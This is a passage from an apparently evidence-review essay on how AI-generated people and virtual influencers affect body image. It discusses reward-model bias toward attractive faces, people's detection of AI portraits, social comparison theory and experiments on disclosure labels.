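The third cause is tuning. Developers show people several pictures, ask which they prefer, and train a second program, called a preference or reward model, to predict the answers. They then adjust the generator until its pictures score well on this model. If people prefer pictures of attractive faces, the generator learns to make faces more attractive.

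In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even among the real photographs. They did so even when asked only about image quality, though the tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

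The researchers then used editing software to vary 40 facial attributes one at a time. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five preference models they tested. They also used a preference model to steer generators given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". On a scale of predicted attractiveness from 0 to 1, faces from one generator, PixArt-α, averaged 0.15 before steering and 0.87 after 20 rounds. In a separate test, tuning also made the faces younger and more female.

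Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on bodies in *Bias at the End of the Score*. Steering with a preference model called PickScore raised the share of sexually explicit or suggestive pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female figures and 7 for male ones. When they steered with two other models, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as white.

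Tests that rely on edited pictures may be unreliable. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) describes an audit in which scoring programs seemed to favour darker skin in synthetic faces. On 210 real faces, that preference disappeared, and the programs gave lower scores to any change from the original pixels, in either direction. The scores may have reflected traces of editing. Editing doesn't explain away the attractiveness result, because Mannering and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.35 between attractiveness and score in two sets of unedited photographs. But the audit's method doesn't work for body type, so it can't show whether the programs favour thin bodies. The evidence that tuning contributes is therefore good for faces but weaker for thinness, which may come mostly from the training pictures.

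### Which personas draw an audience

The personas people follow may differ from a generator's default output. *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement* (Merlo, 2026) examined 157 female virtual characters on Instagram, each with more than 100,000 followers. It excluded male characters because only five met the criteria.

Merlo coded a profile as photorealistic if someone could plausibly mistake its pictures for photographs of a real person, and as "CGI-like" if it was visibly computer-made, like Lil Miquela. Merlo also coded whether the character's face, body and behaviour stayed the same across posts. A second person coded a fifth of the sample, and the two agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

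Of the 157 profiles, 143 were photorealistic and 14 were CGI-like, but 7 of the 12 videos with more than 20 million impressions featured CGI-like characters. Most profiles (122) had a stable identity. Merlo concludes that audiences may respond better to coherent, plainly artificial characters than to ones that might be real.

The evidence for this is thin. Many of the most-watched videos came from the accounts with the most followers, so the older CGI characters may have done well because they were already famous. When videos were ranked by likes relative to followers, photorealistic characters had 9 of the top 11. Merlo ran no statistical tests, partly relied on a personal Instagram account to find profiles, and left out characters that never became popular. But the study does show that a character can reach a very large audience without looking like a real person.

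The popular characters were often idealised. Many of the best-performing images showed characters with large busts and narrow waists, exaggerated in a way Merlo calls close to pornographic. Three characters with very large bodies also got exceptional numbers of likes, though viewers may have been making fun of them.

### Can people tell?

In the largest recent test of portraits, people scored an average of 85.2% at telling real images from AI-generated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 adults aged 20 to 69 one portrait at a time and asked whether it was real or AI. Half of the 20 portraits were photographs, and the rest were versions of such photographs that ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 had made in July 2025.

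A follow-up using the same data, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports that people in their twenties scored 88.5% and people in their sixties scored 65.9%. People on phones scored 3.65 points lower than people on computers, and their scores fell faster with age. Most people see social media on a phone, so the phone results are probably more relevant. Neither study included teenagers.

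Other tests have found much lower accuracy. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz and found that 62% were correct. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on Midjourney pictures chosen to be difficult, and they got 54% right. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised only about 20% of the synthetic faces, which were made with ChatGPT. They also mistook many real photographs for fakes, and their overall accuracy was 41%, worse than guessing.

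The last result is hard to reconcile with Kim and Kim's, since both teams used ChatGPT. Kim and Kim's participants had four practice rounds with feedback, which may have taught them what to look for. Many said they relied on skin texture or a painting-like look, and those who used these cues did better. How researchers choose their pictures may also explain some of the gap. In Hullman and Groh's (2025) experiment with 50,444 people, accuracy depended on scene complexity, viewing time, and whether a human had selected the AI pictures.

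Personas are probably harder to recognise on a real feed than in Kim and Kim's test, because an operator can generate fifty pictures and post the best one, and followers may glance at it for a second or two without wondering whether it is real. People who do wonder will often mistake real photographs for artificial ones. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people in someone's feed are artificial, and that she does as well as Kim and Kim's average participant, who recognised 84.7% of AI portraits and 85.7% of real ones. She would catch about 8 of the 10 fakes but also suspect about 13 of the 90 real people, so most of the people she suspected would be real.

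Very attractive AI faces are not necessarily the hardest to recognise as artificial. When Alvero and colleagues picked out eight AI faces that had been rated especially attractive, people labelled them as AI in 79% of judgements. Perhaps people have learned to treat perfect skin as a warning sign. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that people called real faces real more often than they did faces from newer generators, contrary to an older worry that AI faces had come to look more real than real ones.

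*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts got better at telling real images from AI ones after a 30-minute lesson. Software is also getting better at this. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% on the portraits from Kim and Kim's study, higher than people in their twenties did.

Almost all of these tests use whole pictures or faces. *Perceptions of A.I.-Enhanced Bodies* is a small laboratory study of bodies by Flores Bravo and Ramenzoni. They showed 24 young adults untouched photographs, photographs edited by hand in ordinary apps, and photographs in which an AI tool had altered the body, for example by enlarging the breasts or adding abdominal muscles. Participants spotted the AI edits 83% to 99% of the time but the hand edits only 31% to 60% of the time. The AI edits were crude, so the results are no guide to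 how well people can spot the output of current generators. But they do suggest that people can miss ordinary retouching, as the girls in Kleemans's experiment mostly did with reshaped bodies.

Many viewers, perhaps most young adults who stop to look, can recognise a typical AI portrait, but a carefully chosen one can fool nearly anyone. Separate experiments are needed to test whether recognising a persona as artificial protects people from feeling worse.

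### How this differs from a retouched photograph

Unlike a retouched photo of a real person, an AI-generated model has no original, so critics have no "before" picture to publish and no real person can say she doesn't look like that. The model's body may also be anatomically impossible, which is why Merlo decided against using medical waist-to-hip thresholds to code the characters.

Shops can also now use AI to generate a different model for every product at almost no extra cost, whereas magazines had limited space and had to pay to book, photograph and retouch each model. If small drops in mood add up over a session, as Midgley's study suggested, the number of idealised people someone sees could matter more than how perfect each one is.

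An operator can also design a character for a particular audience, with a suitable age, ethnicity, city and language. Merlo noticed that dark hair and dark eyes were more common among the best-performing image posts (6 of 8) than in the whole sample (62%), and speculated that viewers like characters who resemble them. Merlo had no data on who the viewers were, and with only eight posts the difference could easily be due to chance. But one of the main reasons to expect people not to compare themselves with a computer-generated character is that it is too unlike them, and tailoring, if it works, would remove that reason.

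### Do artificial ideals shift the standard for real people?

Thibodeau describes a "vortex" in which generators learn from the idealised pictures already online and produce more of them. People see these pictures everywhere, come to think of them as normal, and post and like pictures that match. Developers then train the next generators on the result. In Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), the psychologist Katy Bruchmann, who runs a laboratory on social comparison at Santa Clara University, describes a similar cycle in which virtual influencers copy the thinnest celebrities, giving real people a thinner target to aim for.

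Nobody seems to have measured the whole cycle, which would mean following both the pictures and people's standards for years, but researchers have tested parts of it. The week-long study by Bould, Noonan and colleagues suggests that repeatedly seeing thin bodies can change what looks normal.

Alvero and colleagues ran the closest test with AI pictures. They had 570 American adults assess applicants for a customer service role. Every group assessed the same twelve real applicants, mixed in with eight others. Depending on the group, those eight had ordinary photographs, retouched versions of the same photographs, or attractive AI-generated faces.

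People who had seen the AI faces recommended 72.5% of the real applicants for an interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the applicants 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness and 0.15 lower on suitability for the job, both on 7-point scales. The retouched photographs had no such effect.

The experiment doesn't show that AI pictures are worse than retouched ones. The researchers chose AI faces that averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, whereas the ordinary faces averaged 2.99, and the retouching only smoothed and brightened the skin. A photograph of a film star might have had as much effect as the AI faces. The effects were small and did not clearly grow as people saw more AI faces, and the experiment lasted one session. Participants also judged other people, so the study doesn't show that they changed their standards for themselves.

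Evidence is mixed for the other half of the cycle, in which each generation of models idealises people more than the last. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a study of 26,400 synthetic faces, reports that a newer version of Stable Diffusion produced a narrower range of ages than an older one. In Alvero's human ratings, Midjourney's faces became more attractive from version 6 to version 8, but OpenAI's became slightly less attractive between its last two releases. Developers change the training data, filters and tuning together, so even a steady rise in idealisation would not show that AI pictures in the training data had caused it.

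## Why would people compare themselves with someone who does not exist?

Festinger thought people learn most from comparing themselves with others like them, which would make an AI persona a poor comparison. Shibuya explains in *自他の類似性判断の自動性*, a Japanese article on automatic judgements of similarity, that later researchers made this idea more precise. They held that a useful comparison is with someone similar in whatever affects the thing being compared. A factory worker who wonders whether his pay is fair, for example, wants to know what colleagues of his own age, skill and experience earn.

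A person's looks depend on things like age, genes, diet, exercise, and the time and money they can spend on grooming. An AI-generated model has none of these. A woman who notices that the model has a smaller waist than hers learns what an image generator tends to draw, but not whether her own waist is unusual for someone who lives as she does. If people compared themselves only when they could learn something about themselves, a persona would stop affecting them as soon as they recognised it as artificial.

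### Comparing first and correcting later

The main reason is that people mostly do not choose their comparisons. Gilbert, Giesler and Morris (1995) argued in *When comparisons arise* that people compare themselves with others spontaneously and with little effort, and only afterwards consider whether the comparison tells them anything about themselves. If it doesn't, they "mentally undo" it, but they can do so only if they know the comparison is misleading and have enough attention to spare.

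The idea came from Gilbert's work on how people judge character. Someone who sees a man shouting at an airport desk thinks at once that he is bad-tempered, and only then allows for his missed flight. Gilbert and colleagues suspected that people judge themselves in the same order.

They tested this in two experiments, which Shibuya summarises. Participants did a task, such as identifying the expressions of people in photographs, and then learned that someone else had done much better. They knew that this person had been given an easier version of the task or coached in how to do it, so the comparison was not evidence of their own ability. Even so, their ratings of themselves and their self-esteem fell. They then raised their ratings again by taking the other person's advantage into account.

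Gilbert's team also kept some participants' minds busy by making them memorise digits. They argued that if a comparison hurts busy people but not others, the others must have corrected for it. According to *Automatic social comparison* (Bocage-Barthélémy, Chatard and colleagues, 2018), the research had only 68 participants in four groups, when about 128 would be needed for a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The experiments also involved a real rival and a test score, so applying the findings to artificial faces and bodies requires a further inference.

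The account fits fast scrolling well. Suppose a student spends about a second on each post, and ten of the posts show AI-generated models. Given time, she would recognise eight of them as artificial, but she stops to think about only one post in four, so she corrects for about two. The other eight leave her feeling slightly worse, including six she could have recognised. A notice on the picture could tell her that the model is artificial, but she would still need spare attention to correct for the comparison.

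### Does distraction make it worse?

Bocage-Barthélémy and colleagues tested this with idealised bodies. They asked 173 female students in France and Belgium to memorise either four digits or ten. The students then looked at three pictures of women in underwear, whom the researchers had made thinner in Photoshop, or at pictures of a handbag, a lipstick and a scarf. Next, they quickly decided whether strings of letters were real words. People recognise a word faster when related thoughts are already on their minds, so a fast response to negative words suggests negative thoughts.

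Among the women memorising ten digits, those who had seen the thin models recognised negative words about 30 milliseconds faster than those who had seen the accessories (706 against 736 milliseconds, adjusted for their speed on neutral words). Among the women memorising four digits, the difference was not significant. Gilbert's account predicts this pattern if the less busy women had corrected for the comparison.

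However, the researchers had not expected the less busy women to be unaffected by the pictures, and proposed correction as an explanation afterwards. Thin models also brought negative thoughts to mind in the French sample but not in the Belgian one, regardless of how many digits the women were memorising. Recognising a word 30 milliseconds sooner is also not the same as feeling worse about one's body.

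Other experiments found the reverse. Want and colleagues (2015), whose work Bocage-Barthélémy's team describes, had women memorise either eight different digits or one digit repeated eight times while they looked at thin models. Only the women with the easy task ended up in a worse mood and less satisfied with their looks. Want and Saiphoo (2017) found the same in women who said they habitually compare themselves with media images.

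Bocage-Barthélémy and colleagues accept that these studies had enough participants. They suggest that the women, who rated themselves before and after seeing the pictures, guessed what the researchers expected, and that the busy ones were too distracted to respond accordingly. That may be right, but it would imply that some of the drop in the other women's ratings also came from trying to meet the researchers' expectations. Many experiments on idealised images use the same kind of before-and-after ratings.

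A simpler explanation is that the busy women barely took in the pictures. Distraction can reduce the attention people give to a picture, which weakens their reaction, and the attention they have left for correcting that reaction, which leaves it stronger. Scrolling quickly reduces both kinds of attention.

Studies of very short exposures suggest that a glance at a thin model can sometimes be enough to make women more anxious about their bodies. Bocage-Barthélémy's team describes an experiment by Brown and Dittmar (2005) with 75 women. Those who saw thin models for ten seconds reported more anxiety about their weight than those who saw them for 150 milliseconds or not at all. But women who had strongly internalised the thin ideal were more anxious after seeing the models, however long they looked. In two larger experiments, Chatard and colleagues (2017) showed women thin models too briefly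 for them to notice, and the women still reported more anxiety about their appearance. Earlier Dutch studies using the same method found no effect, but each had fewer than 60 participants.

There is reasonable evidence that people can start comparing themselves with others without meaning to, but much weaker evidence that they then correct for the comparison, at least when it is about looks.

### Mannequins, dolls and avatars

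If comparison starts before people ask whether it makes sense, it should also happen with figures that nobody mistakes for a person, such as shop mannequins. In six studies reported in *Standards of Beauty* (Argo and Dahl, 2018), both men and women with low self-esteem about their appearance rated a product more negatively than other shoppers did when a female mannequin displayed it. Argo and Dahl argue that a mannequin represents the normal standard of beauty, which these shoppers believe they fail to meet. The effect disappeared when the mannequin displayed something less related to appearance, such as an umbrella, according to the online magazine of the Global Network for Advanced Management (2017).

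These results are about how people rated the product, so they are only indirect evidence of how people felt about themselves. A shopper who dislikes his own body might look at a slim-fitting jacket on a mannequin and conclude that it won't suit him, without feeling any worse about his body. The umbrella result fits this explanation too, since an umbrella suits everyone.

Experiments with dolls measure body image directly. In *Does Barbie Make Girls Want to Be Thin?*, Dittmar, Halliwell and Ive (2006) read a story about shopping and a birthday party to 162 English girls aged five and a half to eight and a half. The girls followed it in a picture book that showed Barbie, a fuller-figured doll called Emme, or no dolls. They then answered questions about how much they liked their bodies. They also looked at a row of seven figures, from very thin to obese, and coloured in the one most like their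 own and the one they would most like to have.

The results depended on age:

| Age | After Barbie | After Emme | After no dolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5½ to 6½ | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6½ to 7½ | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 7½ to 8½ | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The numbers show how many figures thinner than their own the girls wanted to be, on average. In the two younger groups, girls who had seen Barbie also scored about a point lower on body esteem (on a scale from 6 to 18) than girls who had seen no dolls. Barbie had no significant effect on the oldest girls. Each cell of the table covers only 15 to 20 girls, so the individual averages are rough.

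Dittmar and colleagues suggested that the oldest girls had already internalised the thin ideal and no longer needed the doll to prompt them. Another explanation, which would fit Gilbert's account, is that these girls had learned to discount Barbie as a toy. The last column supports Dittmar and colleagues, because the oldest girls wanted to be almost a whole figure thinner without having seen any doll. If AI personas work in the same way, an experiment with adults could find no immediate effect because the participants had already internalised the ideal.

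Other doll studies give mixed results. In *The Effects of Playing with Thin Dolls* (2010), a Dutch experiment, 117 girls aged 6 to 10 played for ten minutes with a thin doll, an average-sized doll or Lego. Body image did not differ between the groups, although the girls with the average-sized doll ate more in a taste test afterwards. In an American study of 112 girls aged 6 to 8, reported by Newshub (2016), those who had played with a fuller-figured doll were less dissatisfied with their bodies than those who had played with a thin one. That comparison can't show whether the thin doll did harm or the fuller one reassured them. Medical Xpress' *Playing with thin dolls may affect young girls' body image* (2021) describes a British study in which ultra-thin dolls seemed to make girls want thinner bodies, but it had only 30 participants.

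In *Exposure to Barbie*, Rice, Prichard and colleagues (2016) assigned 160 Australian girls aged five to eight to play with Barbie, look at the doll, look at pictures of it, or have a different toy. According to Bocage-Barthélémy's team, the girls internalised the thin ideal more strongly after exposure to Barbie.

Children may not compare themselves with a doll in the way adults compare themselves with an influencer. Dittmar's team thinks that young girls learn what it means to be beautiful by pretending to be Barbie. They cite interviews in which girls aged 10 to 14 remembered wanting to be like Barbie, then rejecting the doll, cutting off its hair and burning its clothes. The doll studies are therefore good evidence that children can take a standard of beauty from an object, but weaker evidence that adults automatically compare themselves with an object.

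The closest test with adults used avatars. *Experimental analysis of the impact of body comparison on non-clinical women* describes two studies in which women looked at figures that other women had rated as attractive, neutral or unattractive. The figures were photographs of real women in the first study and avatars based on those photographs in the second. After each picture, participants rated their own body and how they felt about themselves from 0 to 100.

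In the first study, 40 students rated their own bodies at 38 on average after seeing attractive women, 52 after neutral ones and 61 after unattractive ones. In the second, attractive avatars also had negative effects, but unattractive avatars did not make women feel better, whereas unattractive real women had. This difference is unusual, because Gerber and colleagues found that upward and downward comparisons had effects of about the same size. If the result is replicated, a feed full of artificial people could make viewers feel worse without the reassurance they get from seeing ordinary people.

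Each figure also came with a job and a personality, such as a kind and funny cleaner or a bossy shop assistant. After seeing an attractive real woman, participants were about equally dissatisfied with their own bodies whether she sounded pleasant or unpleasant. A likeable backstory might therefore do little to reduce the effect of an AI persona's looks.

These studies do not show that people compare themselves with avatars spontaneously, because participants had to make the comparison. In the first study, they had to list three things about each person that they would compare with themselves. That may also be why the gap of 14 points between attractive and neutral women was larger than in most experiments with idealised pictures. Each participant saw every kind of picture, so some may have guessed the study's purpose.

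### What other people will expect

Brooke Bennett, who directs a body image laboratory at Clemson University, found with her colleagues that AI-generated images reduced people's satisfaction with their bodies even when they knew the images were artificial. Another explanation, which she suggested to Axios, is that viewers may know this themselves but assume that others don't, and so think "people are going to expect me to look like that too".

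On this account, a viewer doesn't need to see the persona as a rival. A teenager might dismiss a character as fake within a second and still worry that the boys in his class will think a real chest should look like that. Knowing the character is fake wouldn't help him, because his worry is about his classmates, and he may be right about them. Even classmates who know the character is artificial might come to prefer the look.

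Bennett introduced the idea with "I think", and Axios reports it as an interpretation of the finding, without any measurement of what participants believed others expected of them. There is some indirect support. Argo and Dahl explain the mannequin results similarly, because a mannequin can remind shoppers of what society admires even if they never think of competing with it. In the experiment by Alvero and colleagues, people who had seen very attractive AI faces recommended slightly fewer real job applicants for interview, which gives some basis for the fear that artificial faces will make others more demanding. But those participants were judging strangers for a job, while Bennett's explanation depends on what viewers believe about other people's standards. Viewers may overestimate or underestimate those standards.

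### Reasons to expect a weaker comparison

The strongest reason to doubt that people make such comparisons is that artificial figures seem unlike us. *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers* (Stein, Breves and Anders, 2022) measured how similar viewers felt to a human streamer and to a virtual one. The study was about parasocial interaction, the one-sided reaction people have to someone on a screen, such as liking them or wanting to tell them something.

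In one experiment, 179 people, mostly university students, were randomly assigned to watch a three-minute video of one of two streamers on Twitch, a live-streaming site. Both were playing the same part of a horror game and wearing similar witch costumes. One was MeghanYeah, a human, and the other was CodeMiko, a realistic digital character that copies the movements of a real streamer, Youna Kang.

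On a scale from 1 to 5, viewers' one-sided reactions were about equally strong for the virtual streamer (3.09) and the human one (3.00). Viewers saw the virtual streamer as less similar to themselves (1.85 against 2.21) and as having a less human mind (3.35 against 4.07). Viewers who saw a streamer in either of these ways tended to react less strongly. After adjusting for both perceptions, the study found stronger reactions to the virtual streamer, perhaps because it was a novelty.

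Viewers in the study by Stein and colleagues felt less similar to a virtual streamer than to a human one, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but they saw little of themselves in either. They also had little wish to be like either one (1.43 for the virtual streamer and 1.60 for the human, a difference that was not quite significant). A human influencer with a personal trainer and a lighting crew is already very different from most followers, so being artificial may add only a little to the difference. The study did not measure comparison or self-image, so it can't show that viewers compare themselves with virtual streamers any less.

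Makers can also reduce the distance by giving a character human traits. In interviews by Mrad, Ramadan and Nasr, human-like traits set off comparison. A character that complains about its flatmate and cries over a break-up may therefore invite more comparison than a perfect face with no life story, although interviews can't show how many people would have compared themselves with the face alone.

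People may also not know how similar they find someone. Shibuya points to a neglected result from the 1970 study in which job applicants met either "Mr. Clean" or "Mr. Dirty". The 78 applicants all rated themselves about equally similar to the man they met. But the secretary who looked after them judged which man each applicant resembled, based on their clothes, posture and manners, and her judgements predicted changes in their self-esteem. Self-esteem rose among applicants who met the man they resembled, and fell sharply among those who resembled Mr. Dirty but met Mr. Clean. Shibuya concludes that the applicants had judged the similarity without being aware of it. If the secretary made her judgements after the meeting, however, she may have noticed who looked dejected and taken them to be more like Mr. Dirty.

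If that conclusion is right, a viewer might say she has nothing in common with a computer-generated woman of her own age and still react to their resemblance. If she does notice the difference, this may only push her towards contrast, as the selective accessibility model predicts.

The other reason to expect less harm is that people have an excuse for not matching an artificial figure. Someone who envies a real athlete's body may feel that she should have trained harder, but no amount of training would have given her the body in a generated image, so she has no reason to blame herself for lacking it. However, the participants in Gilbert's experiments also had a strong excuse, since they knew that the other person had received help, and their self-ratings still fell at first. An excuse probably shortens the harm more than it prevents it, and it doesn't change other people's expectations.

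### How to tell the explanations apart

One experiment could test these explanations against each other. Two groups would see the same idealised pictures, knowing that they were AI-generated, and one of these groups would have to remember a long number while looking. A control group would see landscapes. All participants would rate their own looks afterwards.

If Gilbert and colleagues are right, the busy viewers should feel worse than the others because they have no attention left to correct the comparison. If Bennett is right, the less busy viewers should feel at least as bad as the busy ones, since imagining what other people expect takes some thought. If people don't compare themselves with figures so unlike them, neither group should feel worse than the people who saw landscapes. A result like Want's, with harm only among the less busy viewers, would count against Gilbert's account but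 wouldn't prove Bennett's, because the busy viewers might have missed the details of the pictures.

The timing of the questions would also help tell these explanations apart. On Gilbert's account, viewers who aren't busy should feel worse for a moment and then recover. A worry about other people's expectations should not fade so quickly, and might grow as the viewer thinks about it. Researchers would therefore need to question some viewers within seconds and others a few minutes later. Most experiments ask for ratings only after the whole set of pictures, by which time a viewer could have corrected for the early ones.

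To test Bennett's idea directly, researchers could tell half of the participants that their friends and classmates also know the pictures are artificial and don't find the look attractive. This should make those participants feel better if they are worried about what other people think, but make little difference if the harm comes from automatically comparing themselves with the picture.

Similarity needs a different test, in which everyone sees the same picture but some people believe it shows a real woman. If being artificial weakens comparison, those people should feel worse than the ones who know a computer made it. Making the character look more like a cartoon would be a less reliable test, because it may also make her less beautiful, and the researchers couldn't tell which change made the difference.

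## What have studies of AI-generated people found?

Women feel slightly worse about their bodies after looking at pictures of AI-generated women. In the best experiment so far, pictures of human influencers had a similar effect, but the study was too small to detect a moderate difference. Telling women that the pictures are artificial has not clearly helped. The evidence comes from about ten studies, several of them small, and the experiments that measured body image recruited only adult women.

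### Do AI-generated people make women feel worse?

For *Filtering Trust* (2026), Brooke Bennett and colleagues showed 296 women who regularly used social media ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators. They told a randomly chosen group of the women about AI's role in making the pictures and told the rest nothing about it. All the women completed two measures of body image and one of trust in technology before and after viewing and rating the pictures.

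Body satisfaction fell in both groups on both measures (all p < .001). Chance alone would produce drops that large in fewer than one in a thousand such studies.

The drop is probably real, but the pictures may not be its only cause. The experiment had no neutral control group, so part of the drop may come from participants getting bored or guessing the study's purpose. Ratings can also drift upwards, as they did in the mirror experiments by Bould and colleagues. If that happened here, the AI pictures lowered ratings by more than the measured drop.

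No group saw photographs of real women either, so the experiment can't show whether ten human influencers would have caused a bigger, smaller or equal drop.

In another 2026 experiment, Hangrui Tian, Jennifer Harriger and colleagues at Pepperdine University recruited 303 American women aged 18 to 74, with an average age of about 37. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* that some of them saw Instagram photos of AI-generated influencers, some saw human influencers, and the rest saw homes and rooms with no people in them.

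The researchers collected 30 images of female influencers confirmed to be AI-generated, with various skin tones and body shapes, wearing anything from bikinis to casual clothes. They paired each one with an image of a little-known human influencer who had similar hair, eyes and pose and showed about as much skin. Eight students then rated every image on how well it matched beauty ideals, how human the person looked and how typical it was of Instagram. The researchers used these ratings to choose 20 AI images, and kept the human images that matched them.

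Women who had seen either kind of influencer were modestly more dissatisfied with their bodies than women who had seen homes. This is the best evidence so far that AI-generated people harm body image. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and they told participants that the study was about social media, mood and well-being. But the control group saw no people, so some of the harm could come from seeing any woman, whether or not she looks perfect.

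Neither kind of influencer changed how satisfied women were with their faces or how interested they were in cosmetic surgery. This is a little surprising, since Alvero's team found that AI pictures were most flattering in how they showed faces. Perhaps women who look at someone in a bikini or gym clothes think mostly about their own bodies. With only about 100 women in each group, the study could also have missed a small effect on how women felt about their faces.

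Women of different ages reacted similarly, although a study of this size would detect only a fairly strong effect of age. The finding matters because most earlier experiments recruited students. A 60-year-old might feel worse than a student when she sees a 22-year-old influencer, because she is further from that ideal. She might also not compare herself with someone that young. If both are true, the two effects could cancel out.

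A smaller experiment in Kaplan's (2025) master's thesis, *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students*, found no significant effect. Kaplan divided 125 psychology students among four sets of pictures: celebrities, AI-generated celebrities, travel scenes and AI-generated travel scenes. The AI travel scenes were a useful control because they could show whether people react to pictures being artificial, regardless of the people in them. The groups did not differ significantly in body dissatisfaction, in how much they compared their looks with other people's, or in satisfaction with their weight, face and appearance.

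Kaplan suggests that the groups were too small, and the arithmetic supports this. A study that compares only scores afterwards, with about 31 women per group, has less than a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 standard deviations, the average for idealised pictures on social media. Kaplan improved the odds somewhat by adjusting for factors such as lasting body dissatisfaction and pressure to be thin. But the photographs of real celebrities had no detectable effect either, and larger experiments have repeatedly found that such photographs do harm. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that AI-generated celebrities are harmless.

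### Does it help to know that the pictures are artificial?

In *Filtering Trust*, women felt worse about their bodies whether or not they had been told about AI's role. The two groups' changes did not differ significantly on either measure (p = .117 and p = .693).

At least some of the informed women probably took in the information, because their trust in technology fell more than the other group's (p = .010). However, they do not seem to have felt any better about themselves.

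But a study can miss a real benefit if it has too few participants. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the gap the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

Suppose that AI pictures lower body satisfaction by the usual 0.31 standard deviations, and that a label halves the harm. The gap between women who see the label and women who don't is then 0.155 standard deviations. The top of the sample-size formula is about 15.7, and dividing it by 0.155 squared (0.024) shows that the study needs about 650 women in each group.

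Asking women how they feel about their bodies before they see any pictures makes a study more sensitive, because women differ a lot to begin with and researchers can then adjust for much of that variation. If scores before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier scores leaves 36% of the variation (1 − 0.8²), and about 235 women per group are enough. *Filtering Trust* compared how much each group changed, a slightly less efficient test that needs about 260 per group.

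The study had about 148 women per group, which on these assumptions gave it a 56% chance of detecting a label that halved the harm. The correlation of 0.8 is a guess, though a reasonable one for two ratings taken minutes apart. If the correlation were 0.9, the study would have been big enough, because it would have needed only about 130 women per group. If it were 0.5, the study would again have needed 650 per group.

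The p-values are also compatible with a label that helps. If the correlation was 0.8, a p-value of .117 corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations between the groups, whichever group did worse. The 95% confidence interval would reach 0.26, which is most of a typical effect. For the other measure, the gap would be only about 0.03, with an interval reaching 0.17. The label is therefore unlikely to have removed nearly all the harm, since that should have shown up on both measures, but a reduction of a third could easily have gone unnoticed.

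Another difficulty is that many of the women who were told nothing may have realised that the pictures were artificial. The average participant in Kim and Kim's study recognised about 85% of AI portraits, though those participants were looking for fakes. If 60% of the uninformed women realised the pictures were artificial, and this helped them as much as a label would have, the gap between the groups would shrink from 0.155 to 0.062. A study without baseline scores would need more than 4,000 women per group to detect a gap that small.

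*#VirtualInfluencer* (Popa, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, also tested a disclaimer. Its participants were 299 white women in the United Kingdom, aged 26 to 41. Half saw a very human-like virtual influencer and half saw a less human-like one, and some women in each half also saw a disclaimer that the influencer was not human. Popa expected the disclaimer to help women correct for the comparison in the way that Gilbert and colleagues describe.

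The human-like influencer left women with lower self-esteem about their appearance and more dissatisfied with their bodies. The disclaimer did not reduce either effect, but with about 75 women in each of the four groups, the study was much too small to settle whether it helps. If the human-like character did 0.31 standard deviations more harm than the other character, and the disclaimer halved that difference, an experiment of this size would detect the improvement only about one time in ten, based on scores taken afterwards.

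The two experiments had results in the same direction. Neither suggests that knowing the people are AI-generated protects viewers completely, but they are weak evidence that it has no protective effect.

### Do they do more or less harm than human influencers?

Tian and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they matched the pictures so closely. Their AI and human influencers seemed to do about the same harm. But with about 100 women per group, and judging only by scores taken afterwards, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between the two only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations. That is larger than the effect of a typical idealised picture. If AI influencers did 50% more or less harm than human ones, the experiment would probably not have detected the difference.

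The researchers also did not mention that any of the influencers were computer-generated, and they had chosen their AI pictures partly from ratings of how human the people looked. Some participants probably thought the women were all real. For them, the experiment compared two sets of apparently real women, so the similar results are not surprising. The finding applies well to someone who scrolls past a realistic AI influencer without noticing anything odd, but it is less informative about a follower of Lil Miquela, who knows that the character is artificial.

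Dolan describes an earlier experiment, by Deng and Jiang (2023), that did tell people in advance. Participants who saw either a human or a virtual influencer felt more anxious about their looks than a control group, but the human influencer had the stronger effect and led to more comparison. This would be expected if people compare themselves less with someone they know doesn't exist.

However, Deng and Jiang showed each group pictures of only one influencer. If the human one happened to be prettier, or dressed more like the participants, that alone could explain the difference. Researchers usually avoid this problem by using many faces, as Tian's team did, so that the quirks of any one face matter less. The result also conflicts with *Filtering Trust*, in which knowing made no significant difference. The two studies measured different feelings with different pictures, and either could be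 wrong, so any explanation for the conflict would be a guess.

*Unveiling the dark side of influencer marketing* (Barari, 2023) came to the opposite conclusion from Deng and Jiang. The first of its two studies used software to estimate followers' well-being from their text responses to Instagram posts by 40 influencers, some human and some virtual. Influencers seemed to reduce well-being, and virtual ones seemed to reduce it more than human ones.

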